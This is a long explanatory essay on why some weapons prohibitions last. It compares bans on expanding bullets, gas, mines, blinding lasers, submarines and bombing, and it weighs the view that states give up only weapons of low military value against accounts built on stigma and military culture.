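# Military utility and the durability of weapons prohibitions

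## What a weapons prohibition is and how to tell whether it lasted

A weapons prohibition is a rule between states that forbids a weapon or a way of using it. Ancient Indian law codes forbade poisoned arrows. Modern treaties began in 1868, when a group of mostly European governments renounced exploding rifle bullets, and now cover weapons from poison gas to blinding lasers. Most of these rules are treaties. Some also bind states as customary law, which develops from settled practice and needs no signature, and a few are tacit understandings between enemies.

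Armies have largely kept expanding bullets out of battle since 1899, while the rules that governments wrote for submarines in the 1930s broke down in the Second World War. A common explanation for the difference is that states keep a ban only when they can do without the weapon. Testing that explanation requires deciding what counts as a ban, what makes a weapon useful, and how long a ban must hold to be considered durable.

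### Bans on use, bans on possession and caps on numbers

A use ban forbids using a weapon in war but leaves states free to own it. For example, the Hague Declaration of 1899 on expanding bullets forbids its parties to fire bullets that "expand or flatten easily in the human body" at each other's soldiers. Trobec (2026) points out in *Old Laws, New Bullets*, a study for the European army commanders' organisation Finabel, that police forces around the world commonly use such bullets.

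A possession ban also covers making, holding and transferring the weapon. Members of the Ottawa Treaty of 1997 gave up anti-personnel mines, the small mines that explode when a person steps on or near them. A member has four years to destroy its stocks and ten to clear its mined land. Ninety-four countries have finished destroying their stocks, more than 55 million mines in all, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), a newsletter article that draws on the campaigners' own annual survey.

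A quantitative limit allows a weapon but caps how many a state may have or how large they may be. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, five powers kept battleships but accepted such caps, mainly to avoid a costly building race. A cap prohibits only what exceeds it, but the treaty belongs in the comparison because battleships were among the weapons those governments valued most.

A peaceful decade is better evidence of a state's intentions under a ban on possessing a weapon than under a ban on using it. Under a use ban, an army can keep its stockpile and break the rule at short notice, so years of peace reveal little about what it intends. Under a possession ban, a state that wants the weapon back must first rebuild its stock, either in secret or after leaving the treaty, so signs that the ban is failing can appear before any fighting starts. Governments have sometimes banned a weapon's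 use first and its possession later, as they did with gas in 1925 and 1993.

Seven cases cover all three kinds. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) rated dozens of attempts at arms control from antiquity onwards. The verdicts below on gas, lasers, submarines and warships follow theirs.

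| Case | Year and instrument | What it forbade | Did war test it? | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expanding bullets | 1899 Hague Declaration | Use in war | Yes, in many wars | In force, and widely kept on the battlefield |
| Blinding lasers | 1995 protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons | Use of lasers designed to blind permanently | Barely: the ban came before the weapon reached the battlefield | In force; rated a success in 2022 |
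| Chemical weapons | 1899 Hague Declaration; 1925 Geneva Protocol; 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention | Gas shells (1899); use (1925); possession as well (1993) | Yes: the 1899 rule failed in the First World War, the 1925 rule largely held on the battlefields of the Second | 1925 and 1993 rules in force; rated generally successful in 2022, with some violators |
| Anti-personnel mines | 1997 Ottawa Treaty | Use, production, stockpiling and transfer | Yes, above all in Ukraine | In force for 162 states; five European members have left, and Ukraine says it has "suspended" the treaty |
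| Submarines | 1930 London Naval Treaty; 1936 London Protocol | Sinking merchant ships without first bringing crew and passengers to safety, with narrow exceptions | Yes, in the Second World War | Rated a failure: compliance collapsed in war |
| Aerial bombing | 1899 and 1907 Hague Declarations; 1907 Hague Regulations | Dropping explosives from balloons and the like; bombarding undefended towns | Yes, in both world wars | 1899 ban expired in 1905; 1907 declaration formally in force, without practical effect |
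| Naval tonnage | 1922 Washington, 1930 and 1936 London treaties | Exceeding agreed numbers and sizes of warship | No: the caps governed peacetime building and broke down before the Second World War | Lapsed |

### The 1868 Declaration and the two ideas behind most bans

According to a Red Cross note reproduced in lagen.nu's *St Petersburg Declaration relating to Explosive Projectiles, 1868*, the Russian military invented a bullet in 1863 that exploded on hitting something hard, mainly to blow up ammunition wagons. Four years later, a modified version could explode on contact with something soft, such as a human body. The Russian government did not want to use this bullet or let another country gain an advantage from it, so it proposed a common ban. Humanity was probably not the only motive, since Trobec reports that the Russians also feared an expensive arms race.

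Delegates from sixteen states met in St Petersburg. Some wanted to discuss new military technology in general, but met resistance. Britain, which had the smallest army of the great powers and relied on better equipment to make up for it, argued against regulating inventions whose future nobody knew. Sweden's delegation agreed that "one cannot prejudge the progress of science". The parties renounced only projectiles under 400 grammes that were explosive or carried fulminating or inflammable substances, and only in wars among themselves. The obligation lapsed if a non-party joined such a war.

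The reasoning that the delegates put before this rule has lasted longer than the bullet. In the text, formally titled the *Declaration Renouncing the Use, in Time of War, of Explosive Projectiles*, they argued that the only legitimate object of war is to weaken the enemy's military forces, and that disabling as many men as possible is enough to do that. They concluded that arms that "uselessly aggravate the sufferings of disabled men, or render their death inevitable" go beyond that object and are therefore contrary to the laws of humanity.

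Lawyers call the resulting principle the prohibition of unnecessary suffering. It forbids only wounds worse than the military purpose requires, so anyone applying it has to compare the injury with the advantage gained. This matters for the theory that states ban only what they can spare, because a weapon that wins battles can hardly cause "useless" suffering in the 1868 sense. The law therefore tends to prohibit weapons of little military value, and a list of successful bans would contain many of them even if military value had no effect on whether states later complied.

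Almost every government accepts the principle that weapons should not cause unnecessary suffering, but governments have never agreed on what it means. Watts (2015), in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, traces part of the disagreement to a change of wording. A non-binding declaration of 1874 condemned weapons "calculated to cause" unnecessary suffering, which suggests that the designer must have intended it. The English version of the 1899 Hague rules has "of a nature to cause", which seems to cover any weapon with that effect. At a meeting of experts in the 1970s, some objected to the whole phrase, arguing that all suffering in war is unnecessary.

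The other idea concerns indiscriminate effect. If the only legitimate object is to weaken military forces, then harming people outside those forces serves no legitimate object, and a weapon is suspect if its user cannot direct it at soldiers or if nobody can confine its effects to them. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) finds this principle of distinction in the 1868 text too. The exploding bullet would have passed this test easily, since a rifleman aims it at one man. A mine passes less easily because the victim sets it off, and the victim may be a farmer who comes along ten years after the war. *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026), a summary from the clearance charity Mines Advisory Group (MAG), reports that landmines and unexploded ordnance killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, about 84 per cent of them civilians.

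Concern about suffering motivated the rules on expanding bullets, blinding lasers and, at first, gas. Concern for civilians motivated those on mines, submarines and bombing. The naval treaties were instead meant to limit an arms race.

### Marginal military value

A weapon's marginal military value is how much better a force could do with it than with the best permitted substitute, after the enemy has adapted. This value can be small even for a very destructive weapon.

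An ordinary rifle bullet that hits an advancing soldier will usually put him out of the fight. An exploding bullet makes a far worse wound, but the attacking force still loses only one man, so the explosive adds almost no military value. It adds much more to an artillery shell, because solid shot harms only what it strikes while a bursting shell reaches everyone nearby. This difference explains the 400-gramme line, an arbitrary figure that served to separate rifle ammunition from artillery. The delegates thought explosive rifle bullets were unnecessary in a way that explosive shells were not.

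The value also depends on the task. An exploding bullet can set off an ammunition wagon that an ordinary one would only pierce. A British officer, Major Fosbery, had been using his own design since 1863 to find the range in steep mountains, where distances are hard to judge, and reported that it also had a "strong moral effect" on the enemy. The Russian delegation asked for only a partial ban, but the conference banned all such bullets. The states of 1868 therefore gave up some military value, but not much, and most of it was in tasks other than shooting at infantry.

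People most easily forget the part of the definition about adaptation. Gas does most harm to troops without masks. Once both armies carry masks, its effect on masked soldiers is what counts. That effect is smaller but real, because a mask narrows a soldier's view, makes breathing harder and worsens his aim, as Scharre and Lamberth note.

### Value on the day of signing and value in war

Governments sign a weapons prohibition based on an estimate of the weapon's military usefulness, and that estimate can be badly wrong. At The Hague in 1899, they agreed not to drop explosives from balloons for five years. By 1907 the weapon had still hardly been used, but aviation had advanced and expectations had changed. Many states, especially the great powers, had become more cautious about restricting themselves. According to the Red Cross note in lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (XIV) on Explosives from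 Balloons, 1907*, Britain and the United States were the only great powers to ratify the renewed ban.

The estimate of a weapon's value made beforehand helps to explain why states accept a rule, and what armies learn about its value later in war should explain whether they keep it. The theory becomes impossible to refute if a historian confuses the two and infers value from the outcome, deciding that a weapon must have been valuable because states broke the ban, or worthless because they kept it. A fair test needs evidence of value that is independent of the ban's fate, such as staff papers, trials, budgets or results in battle.

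It also needs to specify to whom the weapon is valuable, because one army may depend on a weapon that its neighbour can do without. Britain's caution in 1868, for example, followed from the size of its army.

### What counts as lasting

Durability is how long a prohibition restrains behaviour, especially when a party at war has a reason to break it. Only one of the three common measures of success fully captures this.

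Counting signatures is the easiest way to judge whether a prohibition lasted, but also the least informative. The 1907 balloon declaration is still formally in force because it was to run until a third peace conference, which never met. Yet France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Russia never ratified it, and nobody would call it a working restraint on bombing. Compliance in peacetime is better evidence, particularly when a ban on possession requires a state to scrap weapons it has paid for, but it doesn't show what that state would do if it were losing a war. Compliance under wartime pressure is the hardest test to pass and the closest measure of durability.

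States signed the submarine rules of the 1930s, but the rules failed in war. No treaty covered German sawback bayonets in the First World War, yet Germany withdrew them after reports that British and French troops were torturing and killing soldiers caught carrying one. Scharre and Lamberth conclude from cases like these that an agreement's legal status has little or no bearing on its success, which they judge by whether it restrains states in practice.

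The mine ban is harder to judge. In December 1997, 122 countries signed it in two days, and its members went on to destroy millions of stockpiled mines. Then Landmine Monitor (2025), the campaigners' annual survey, reported indications of new mine use by Ukraine, a member at war. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice of withdrawal between June and August 2025. Under the treaty, a withdrawal takes effect after six months unless the state is drawn into armed conflict in the meantime (Human Rights Watch, 2025). All five were at peace and left lawfully, the last of them in February 2026. Their exit still counts against the ban's durability, because the treaty no longer restrains them.

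Conversely, an unbroken record does not always show that a ban is durable. If no army at war has had a strong reason to use the weapon, as may be true of blinding lasers, the ban has not been tested in wartime.

Armies also sometimes stop following a rule's wording but keep to the restraint behind it, as they have with the 1868 Declaration. They now routinely fire 40-millimetre grenades, explosive heavy machine-gun rounds and 20-millimetre cannon shells, all of which, on Trobec's reading, appear to violate the text. Trobec argues that the core of the rule is intact, and Scharre and Lamberth similarly describe it as overtaken by technology but "adhered to in spirit". That seems right, but armies did stop following the wording as small explosive rounds became useful on the modern battlefield. They still renounce bullets designed to explode inside a person, which had little military value to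 begin with.

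## The view that states give up only the weapons they can spare

The states that banned exploding bullets in 1868 gave up little by doing so, and some scholars think the same is true of every weapons ban that lasts. Royse (1928) made the boldest version of this argument in *Aerial Bombardment*, which argued that no modern state had ever willingly accepted limits on an effective weapon when it stood to lose by them. He concluded from the record of conferences on the laws of war since 1856 that governments restrict a weapon "in inverse proportion, more or less, to its effectiveness". At The Hague in 1899, for instance, they condemned expanding bullets and bombing from free balloons, which hardly worked, but did not restrict high-explosive shells or torpedoes.

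Royse traced this pattern to the lack of any authority above states. A government can limit how its citizens compete because it has power over all of them, but nobody has that power over two states at war. The only other check he saw was public feeling, which he thought much weaker than military interest.

Some of his evidence comes from cases in which military needs changed. In 1856, European governments agreed to abolish privateering, in which a state licensed private ships to capture enemy merchant vessels. The United States refused because it had a small navy and would need privateers in a war against a large one. It accepted the ban as its navy grew. Explosive bullets proved useful in air combat during the First World War, and in 1923 a commission at The Hague drafted rules that would have allowed aircraft to fire them, but the rules never became a treaty.

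States also took different positions on the same weapon depending on how useful it was to them. When Russia proposed a ban on submarine torpedo boats in 1899, Britain, Germany and Italy, whose large fleets were the likely targets, were willing to accept one if every other state did. France, the Netherlands, Turkey and several other states with weaker navies voted against the ban to keep a cheap defence. A state may therefore support a ban because the weapon would help its rivals more than itself. Captain Fisher, the American naval officer who introduced Royse's book, found the same reasoning in Britain a century earlier. When the prime minister, William Pitt, paid the inventor Robert Fulton to develop a submarine, Earl St Vincent called Pitt a fool for encouraging "a mode of war which they who commanded the seas did not want".

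Royse also predicted that air forces would bomb civilians to break an enemy nation's morale, and in the Second World War they did. But most of his evidence concerns what governments would sign, and it is little help in judging whether their armies later complied.

More recent writers make a similar but milder argument. In *Emerging Technologies and LOAC Signaling*, an article on the law of armed conflict, Jensen (2015) discusses a church council's attempt to ban the crossbow in 1139. The crossbow allowed a peasant to kill an expensively trained knight, and Jensen concludes that it "proved too useful to constrain". He thinks nations that have limited weapons have done so "mostly for practical battlefield reasons".

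### Watts's six factors and Crootof's eight

In 2015 two American legal scholars studied the history of weapons law to find out what makes regulation succeed, and they produced overlapping lists of factors. Watts looked for the properties of a weapon that make states willing to regulate it. Crootof (2015), in *The Killer Robots Are Here*, asked what successful bans have in common, and counted a ban as successful only if states both enacted it and used the weapon less as a result.

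| Subject | Watts | Crootof |
|---|---|---|
| Military effect | Effectiveness (listed first) | The weapon is ineffective (listed third) |
| Substitutes | No separate factor; partly covered by effectiveness | Other means can achieve the same objective (listed fourth) |
| Wounds | Whether ordinary military medicine can treat them | Unnecessary suffering |
| Harm to civilians | No separate factor; treated as a general legal principle | The weapon is inherently indiscriminate |
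| History of the weapon | Novelty; how widely armies have deployed it | Earlier regulation of the same or a similar weapon |
| Balance of power | Disruptiveness | None |
| Public opinion | Notoriety | Public concern and campaigning |
| The agreement itself | None | A clear and narrow ban; enough commitment from states |

Watts says that effectiveness "may be" the most important factor, since states have "rarely been willing to forfeit the service of a truly effective weapon". He divides effectiveness into access, the ability to reach enemies whom other weapons cannot, and dominance, the capacity to win a battle or a whole war. His main example of dominance is the atomic bomb. Incendiary weapons provide access because burning liquid can get into a bunker and spread, and states have kept them for use against soldiers despite long campaigns about the suffering they cause. He thinks incendiaries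 have been hard to regulate partly because few other weapons can do the same job, so uniqueness matters as part of access, though he does not list it as a separate factor.

Crootof treats uniqueness as a separate factor. She expressly declines to weigh her eight factors against one another, but she observes that in most failed bans the weapon was extremely effective and nothing else at the time could do what it did. She calls both features "crucial". Scharre and Lamberth report that both scholars consider effectiveness arguably the most important factor, which goes further than Crootof does. Crootof's later article, *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, merges the two lists into twelve conditions. The first two are that the weapon is ineffective and that other means exist, although she does not call the order a ranking.

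A weapon can be effective without being unique, which helps to explain why a state might give up one that works. A laser that permanently blinds a soldier would put him out of action, but Crootof points out that a laser that dazzles him temporarily can often do the same. The blinding laser therefore has little marginal military value, even though it is effective.

Neither Watts nor Crootof thinks that military value alone determines whether a weapon can be prohibited. Watts accepts that political, cultural or religious factors may sometimes outweigh the weapon's own characteristics, and he credits persistent campaigners with winning restrictions on mines, which were both effective and widely deployed. Crootof rejects the claim that states can never ban an effective weapon, citing chemical weapons and, more tentatively, mines as exceptions. The mine example has become weaker since she wrote,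 because five European states have left the mine ban treaty.

Watts writes that chemical weapons "never appeared to offer sufficient military advantage", but Crootof says they have proved useful in many situations. The chemical weapons ban supports the theory if Watts is right and is an exception to it if Crootof is right.

These lists are more useful for suggesting hypotheses than for testing them. Crootof's appendix covers nine kinds of weapon, from crossbows to lasers, and she draws eight factors from them. With nearly as many factors as weapons, and no weights on the factors, some combination will fit almost any outcome. Watts, whose list has the same problem, acknowledges that one weapon may have some features that make regulation more likely and others that make it less likely.

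### Military value against "perceived horribleness"

Scharre and Lamberth simplify these two lists. They first ask whether states want a limit at all, which they call its desirability. They ask separately whether a limit can work in practice, for example because states can see who is breaking it.

Desirability depends on a weapon's military value and its "perceived horribleness", which covers cruel wounds, harm to civilians, and the danger of upsetting the political order or setting off an arms race. Each government has to weigh its wish to keep the weapon against its wish to deny it to its enemies. Scharre and Lamberth consider military value the most important influence on this decision, because states want security above all.

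Proponents of this view illustrate it mainly by comparing nuclear weapons with gas. Nuclear weapons cause more suffering, kill more civilians and do more lasting damage to the environment. If horror decided what states ban, they would have given up nuclear weapons first. Yet most states have renounced gas, while the states that have nuclear weapons keep them because nothing else gives such a decisive advantage. Nuclear weapons should also have been easier to ban, since far fewer states can build them than can make gas, and Scharre and Lamberth argue that limits are easier to agree on when few states must take part.

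This comparison covers only one pair of weapons, and they differ in other ways too. A government may keep nuclear weapons mainly to deter an attack and never expect to use them, so their value differs somewhat from the battlefield value of a bullet or a shell.

States are more easily swayed by horror at a weapon when it adds little to what they already have. A bullet that leaves glass splinters in the body makes surgery harder because X-rays do not show glass, but it is no more likely to disable the soldier than an ordinary bullet. An army loses almost nothing by giving it up, so even a modest objection to the wound is enough to persuade it to do so.

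### Herbicides and tear gas in Vietnam

*Norms, Military Utility, and the Use/Non-use of Weapons* (Martin 2016) examines how U.S. officials reasoned when they decided to use herbicides and irritants such as tear gas in Vietnam. Lists of treaties give little evidence of such reasoning. In international relations, realists hold that states, having no government above them, must put their own security first and so will use weapons that work, especially in war. Constructivists reply that norms, or shared standards of right conduct, also restrain states. To address this dispute, Martin, a realist, asked what part military utility and norms each played in the Vietnam decisions.

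She read government memoranda, military reports, memoirs and press coverage to see whether officials argued from consequences or from what was right for a country like theirs. She distinguished three kinds of usefulness. A weapon is technically effective if it has the intended effect on the target, tactically useful if it helps in the current war, and strategically effective if it serves the country's wider aims, which for the United States included avoiding a nuclear war.

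The argument about herbicides began in 1961, when the military wanted to strip the leaves from plants along roads and in border areas to prevent ambushes, and to destroy crops that fed the enemy. Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, told President Kennedy that the "basic problem" was to weigh the effects within Vietnam against hostile reactions abroad. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, expected a Communist propaganda campaign about germ warfare but thought the military benefit was worth it. Kennedy approved a limited trial of defoliation in November 1961. His advisers were divided over crop destruction, but he approved a trial of it in October 1962.

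Even the opponents argued in these terms. Edward Murrow, who ran the US Information Agency, objected that Americans did not traditionally use food as a weapon. But he began his memo by conceding that if defoliants would win Vietnam and doing without them would lose it, "then we must use them". He wrote that the United States should stop to consider the wider implications only if it might win either way. Murrow was applying the idea of marginal military value, since his moral objection could decide the matter only if defoliants made little difference to the result.

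The trials never settled whether spraying helped. Some officials pointed out that bare trunks and branches still hid ambushes, and that clearer lines of sight helped attackers as well as defenders. Operations continued because forces in the field kept asking for them, so critics in effect had to prove that the herbicides were useless. These decisions depended on how valuable the military believed the weapon was. Aircraft sprayed almost 77 million litres between 1961 and 1971.

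Senior officials resisted tear gas less. After a press report in March 1965 caused an outcry, the administration paused its use. That September, an American officer used it without permission where civilians and fighters were mixed, and newspapers praised the result as humane. By December, senior commanders could use it as they saw fit. Troops then used it to drive people out of tunnels and combined it with conventional weapons to make attacks deadlier. Martin found little sign that the administration tried to confine it to humanitarian purposes.

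Norms did affect these decisions. Because of them, officials referred the use of herbicides to the president, ran trials, and for a time required Washington's approval for each mission to destroy crops. But officials mostly treated the norms as a political problem that they could reduce. They spoke of "weed killers" and avoided the term "chemical warfare". The Pacific command suggested that South Vietnam first use tear gas on its own rioters, so that it could say it was only treating its enemies as it treated its citizens.

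One norm eventually had a larger effect. Officials had justified the herbicides as harmless to people, but in 1969 a study linked an ingredient of one of them, Agent Orange, to stillbirths and malformations in mice. The Defense Department restricted Agent Orange and then, in April 1970, stopped using it despite the military's protests. By then the United States was also winding down its part in the war.

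Martin concludes that norms discouraged the use of these agents but that military usefulness decided the outcome. The documents support her, with some limits. She acknowledges that critics may call this an easy case for realism, since she chose weapons that a country at war did use. Government officials also tend to write memos in terms of practical advantages and drawbacks, whatever they privately feel. Martin answers that moral arguments could appear in such papers, and cites a 1958 policy statement that ruled out preventive war as "unacceptable".

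A more serious difficulty is that her third kind of usefulness takes into account the political harm to a state that uses the weapon. If breaking a norm makes a weapon less "useful", usefulness will seem to explain decisions that were partly due to the norm.

The study also does not show how the United States would have acted under a ban that it agreed applied to its weapons. American officials maintained that the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which the United States had signed but not ratified, did not cover herbicides or tear gas. In 1969 the UN General Assembly voted 80 to 3 that it did, with the United States among the three against. Lethal gas, which the United States held in large quantities but never used in Vietnam, would be a better test. Martin believes that it had no military use there but leaves the evidence for later work.

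### A weak form and a strong form

As a prediction, the theory has a weak form and a strong form. In the weak form, the lower a weapon's marginal military value, the more likely a ban on it is to last. In the strong form, only bans on low-value weapons last. Neither form implies that every such ban will last, since a government may break a rule out of carelessness or spite.

Either prediction can be proved wrong only if marginal military value excludes the enemy's retaliation and the damage to a government's reputation. Those may be very good reasons to obey a ban, but they belong to rival explanations.

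The weak form is a claim about many cases, so a single exception does not refute it. It is wrong if the bans that lasted covered weapons about as valuable as those covered by the bans that collapsed. A list of successful bans on feeble weapons is not enough to support it, because the weapons that get banned tend to be feeble. A fairer test is to follow one weapon over time. If the weak form is right, states will start to leave the treaty, reinterpret it or break it when the weapon becomes more valuable and the rule stays the same.

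One clear case would refute the strong form of this view. A state at war would have to possess a banned weapon, know that it offered a large advantage over its substitutes, and still keep the ban.

Scharre and Lamberth reject the strong form of this view. They agree that most successful bans cover weapons that are not very effective, but call it "oversimplified" to conclude that states cannot ban a useful one. They cite gas, since the threat alone forces enemy troops into protective gear and slows them down. They argue that far more states would use it if only military value mattered, and that most refrain because the suffering outweighs the advantage and because they fear retaliation in kind.

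This argument disproves the claim that states ban only worthless weapons. It is less effective against the strong form stated here, because a weapon can have some value and still add little to what an army can already do. Someone who shares Watts's low opinion of gas could accept everything Scharre and Lamberth say about masks and protective gear, and reply that ordinary artillery shells work nearly as well.

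## The view that beliefs decide: public stigma and military culture

An army can judge a weapon's worth only if its officers have studied it, trained with it and are willing to consider using it. Scholars who give most weight to beliefs therefore argue that a weapon may look useless in wartime because people rejected it years earlier. If so, its low value is partly a result of restraint and cannot fully explain that restraint.

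Scholars who hold this view disagree about whose beliefs matter. Some stress stigma, a shared judgement that a weapon is shameful to use, however well it works in battle. Others stress military culture, the beliefs within an armed service about the right way to fight. Gas shells, for example, might go unused because politicians and voters find them abhorrent, or because artillery officers consider them a nuisance.

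### How a stigma can make a weapon unusable

The political scientists Richard Price and Nina Tannenwald argued that stigma was important in a chapter on chemical and nuclear weapons in Katzenstein's *The Culture of National Security* (1996). They called the stigma attached to each weapon a taboo.

They began with wars in which a country held back although, in their view, it had no reason to fear retaliation in kind. For gas, they listed the Spanish Civil War, the Korean War, the French wars in Indochina and Algeria, the Vietnam War and the Soviet war in Afghanistan. The Afghan case is disputed because the American government accused Soviet forces of using chemical agents there. For nuclear weapons, they pointed to the decade after 1945, when the United States had a near monopoly but dropped no bomb in the crises over Berlin, Korea and the islands of Quemoy and Matsu. In 1991 it effectively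 ruled out using nuclear weapons against Iraq, which had none.

Price and Tannenwald's most useful example for testing the low-value theory comes from the Pacific in the Second World War. They think gas would have been "enormously effective" against Japanese soldiers dug into caves and tunnels, but the United States did not use it.

Cases like these weaken the idea that only fear of retaliation keeps such weapons out of war, but they do not prove that stigma prevented their use. A government may also hold back because it has no suitable stocks or doubts that the weapon will work. Price and Tannenwald accept that several factors kept American leaders from using nuclear weapons, including a shortage of bombs, disagreements over policy and chance.

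Proponents of this view reject the claim that gas became taboo because it was useless. Wind and the burden of supply made it awkward to use, but experts never agreed that it had no advantages, and military establishments often assessed it favourably. This is good evidence that gas had some military value, but weaker evidence that it was much better than high explosive.

Price and Tannenwald's argument about preparation is more original. Historians commonly give three reasons why the main European enemies did not use gas against each other in the Second World War: each side threatened to retaliate, governments abhorred the weapon, and armed forces were not ready to use it. Price and Tannenwald argued that armies were not ready because legal and moral opposition between the wars had kept gas from becoming a standard weapon. A staff officer who advised against gas in 1940 might therefore have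 been right about its immediate value, but only because of earlier decisions by others that the stigma had influenced.

Price and Tannenwald made a similar argument about retaliation. Governments also feared fire-bombing and submarine attacks on merchant ships, yet that fear did not prevent either. Retaliation with gas seemed a special danger, they argued, because statesmen had spent decades treating gas as different from other weapons. If so, deterrence and stigma are hard to separate, because the stigma helped make the threat of retaliation effective.

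### A taboo built partly by accident

Price and Tannenwald traced the origins of the taboo using what philosophers call genealogy, which follows a moral rule back through the chance events and arguments that produced it. The Hague conference of 1899 banned shells designed to spread asphyxiating gas before anyone had developed one. Delegates accepted the ban largely because they thought it unimportant.

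After the First World War, the chemical industry and supporters of gas warfare in the United States and Britain exaggerated what new gases could do because they wanted tariffs on foreign chemicals and money for their chemical warfare departments. Opponents of gas described the same horrors for the opposite reason, so for some time hardly anyone contradicted either side. The resulting alarm helped prompt new attempts to ban gas.

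At the Washington conference of 1921–22, a subcommittee of experts unanimously recommended treating gas like any other weapon and forbidding only its use against cities and other large groups of civilians. Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, instead pushed through an absolute ban on using it first. The other delegates agreed partly because they thought the ban restated existing rules, and partly because it would not stop them from preparing for chemical war. The treaty never came into effect, but its clause on gas became the basis of the 1925 Geneva Protocol.

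This history partly supports the low-value theory, since governments in 1899 and 1922 believed they were giving up little. But the 1899 ban had consequences its drafters did not expect. Price and Tannenwald think governments probably would not have agreed to ban gas between the wars without that earlier rule to reaffirm, even though armies had broken that rule on a large scale.

Governments also changed how they defended gas. When Germany released chlorine in the First World War, its officials argued that gas was no crueller than tearing soldiers apart with shellfire. In the American debate over the Geneva Protocol, Senator David Reed complained that a ban would force soldiers to bayonet and machine-gun their enemies "instead of blinding them for an hour or so". Iraq did not admit using gas against Iran until the last year of their war in the 1980s. Even then, its leaders said they supported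 the general rule against gas and claimed a right to defend their territory.

Price and Tannenwald take this change as a sign that the taboo had grown stronger, because Iraq no longer tried to defend gas as humane. That seems a fair reading of what governments felt able to say, but it is less reassuring about the taboo's durability, because Iraq used the gas anyway.

The taboo has also protected some people better than others. The 1899 declaration bound its parties only in wars among themselves. Italian officials justified their use of gas in Ethiopia in 1935–36 partly by calling the country "not worthy of the rank of a civilized nation". Price and Tannenwald suggest that gas did not become routine after Ethiopia partly because European governments regarded war with one another as a separate matter. However, fear of retaliation would produce much the same pattern, because the major European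 powers, unlike Ethiopia, could respond with gas.

### The same bomb, judged differently

Nuclear weapons better illustrate how views of a weapon can change. In 1945, American leaders regarded the atomic attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki largely as a continuation of the fire-bombing of Japanese cities. General George Marshall, the Army Chief of Staff, briefly explored using atomic bombs to support an invasion. President Truman later treated nuclear weapons as special and kept them under civilian control. President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, tried to reverse this and make small nuclear weapons as usable as any other weapon.

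Price and Tannenwald found that when Eisenhower and Dulles discussed how to end the Korean War in 1953, public opposition to nuclear weapons seemed to worry them more than any material obstacle. Neither man shared the public's objection, but both had to treat it as a reason not to use the weapons. During the 1958 crisis over Quemoy and Matsu, State Department officials who thought Dulles was too eager for a nuclear strike estimated how many civilians it would kill, which may have made him less eager. By the 1991 Gulf War, a senior official could reportedly dismiss the nuclear option by saying "We just don't do things like that."

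The Soviet Union was also building a large nuclear arsenal in the 1950s, so stigma and the danger of retaliation grew together. Price and Tannenwald acknowledge this and add that moral and practical concerns may be hard to tell apart. Their theory is therefore as hard to test as Martin's case for military utility, because either can explain why a president gave up a weapon for fear of public outrage. A better test is a case in which a weapon would clearly help in battle and the enemy cannot effectively retaliate. A leader who still refuses to use it is probably not acting on military value alone.

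### Marshall's proposal to use gas

The Pacific islands come close to such a case, and a senior officer did want to break the rule there. In May 1945, Marshall suggested using gas on a limited scale against pockets of Japanese soldiers still holding out on outlying islands, away from dense civilian populations. American troops had suffered heavy losses attacking such positions.

Dolan (2013) uses this proposal in *Unthinkable and Tragic* to explain how people who share a taboo can still break it. He draws on psychological research into sacred values, which people refuse to trade for ordinary goods such as money or convenience. Someone who regards gas as taboo will refuse to use it to save money, and may be offended by the suggestion. But if keeping the taboo means losing something else he holds sacred, such as the lives of soldiers in his care, he may decide to use gas and regard the decision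 as tragic, while still believing in the taboo.

This suggests that a taboo is a commitment that competes with others rather than a fixed barrier. It also helps explain why Edward Murrow was prepared to drop his objection to herbicides if the Vietnam War depended on them. Such a taboo is strongest when breaking it would only make a campaign quicker or cheaper, and weakest when the alternative is mass casualties or defeat.

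A low-value theorist would make nearly the same prediction, since a weapon that saves many soldiers usually has a high military value too. It is also unclear how far Marshall shared the taboo. According to notes of his meeting with Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, he argued that gas was no less humane than phosphorus or flamethrowers. This suggests he thought the distinction mistaken, although he may also have been trying to make a painful choice easier to accept.

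The comparison with flamethrowers shows that people did not simply rank weapons by the suffering they caused. As Legro (1994) notes in *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II*, the Allies came to accept burning Japanese soldiers alive in caves, but some considered using gas for the same task illegitimate. The United States did not adopt Marshall's proposal.

### Which weapons will the public accept?

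Historians can rarely tell how much a leader's dislike of a weapon came from doubts about whether it worked. A survey experiment can separate dislike from doubt more cleanly because the researchers choose what to tell people about a strike. For *Too brutal for war* (2026), Allison, Herzog and Sukin surveyed 1,046 American adults in January 2023 about hypothetical strikes in which the United States was supporting Japan in a conflict with Russia or China.

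They used a conjoint experiment, in which the features of each option vary at random. One strike might use a conventional weapon, kill few civilians and have a modest chance of success, while another might use a nuclear weapon and be almost certain to succeed. By comparing many such choices, they could estimate how much each feature affected support while holding the others constant.

Expected civilian deaths mattered most to people, and effectiveness mattered too. But even when the expected deaths and the chance of success were the same, people had a clear order of preference: cyber attacks, conventional strikes, cluster munitions, chemical weapons, biological weapons and finally nuclear weapons.

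In *What Makes a Weapon Too Horrific to Use?*, an article for the Irregular Warfare Initiative, the same researchers report that when respondents had to choose between a highly effective nuclear strike and a conventional one that was seven times as likely to fail, 76 per cent chose the conventional strike. The difference in success rates may have been smaller than that ratio suggests, since a strike with a 65 per cent chance of success is seven times as likely to fail as one with a 95 per cent chance. In another comparison, which used those two success rates, preference for a low-fatality strike with a 65 per cent chance of success was 23 percentage points higher than for a high-fatality strike with a 95 per cent chance.

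Greater effectiveness also increased support much more for weapons that people already considered legitimate than for weapons that aroused strong moral opposition, where the effect was limited. This fits the stigma theory well, because it suggests that people give a weapon's advantages less weight if they already reject the weapon, rather than simply subtracting its horror from its advantages.

The result does not completely isolate moral feeling. Allison and colleagues say that a weapon's name stands in for other characteristics people associate with it. Someone told that a nuclear strike would kill few civilians might still worry about radioactive fallout. A respondent might also reject a nuclear strike for fear that Russia or China would retaliate with their own nuclear weapons.

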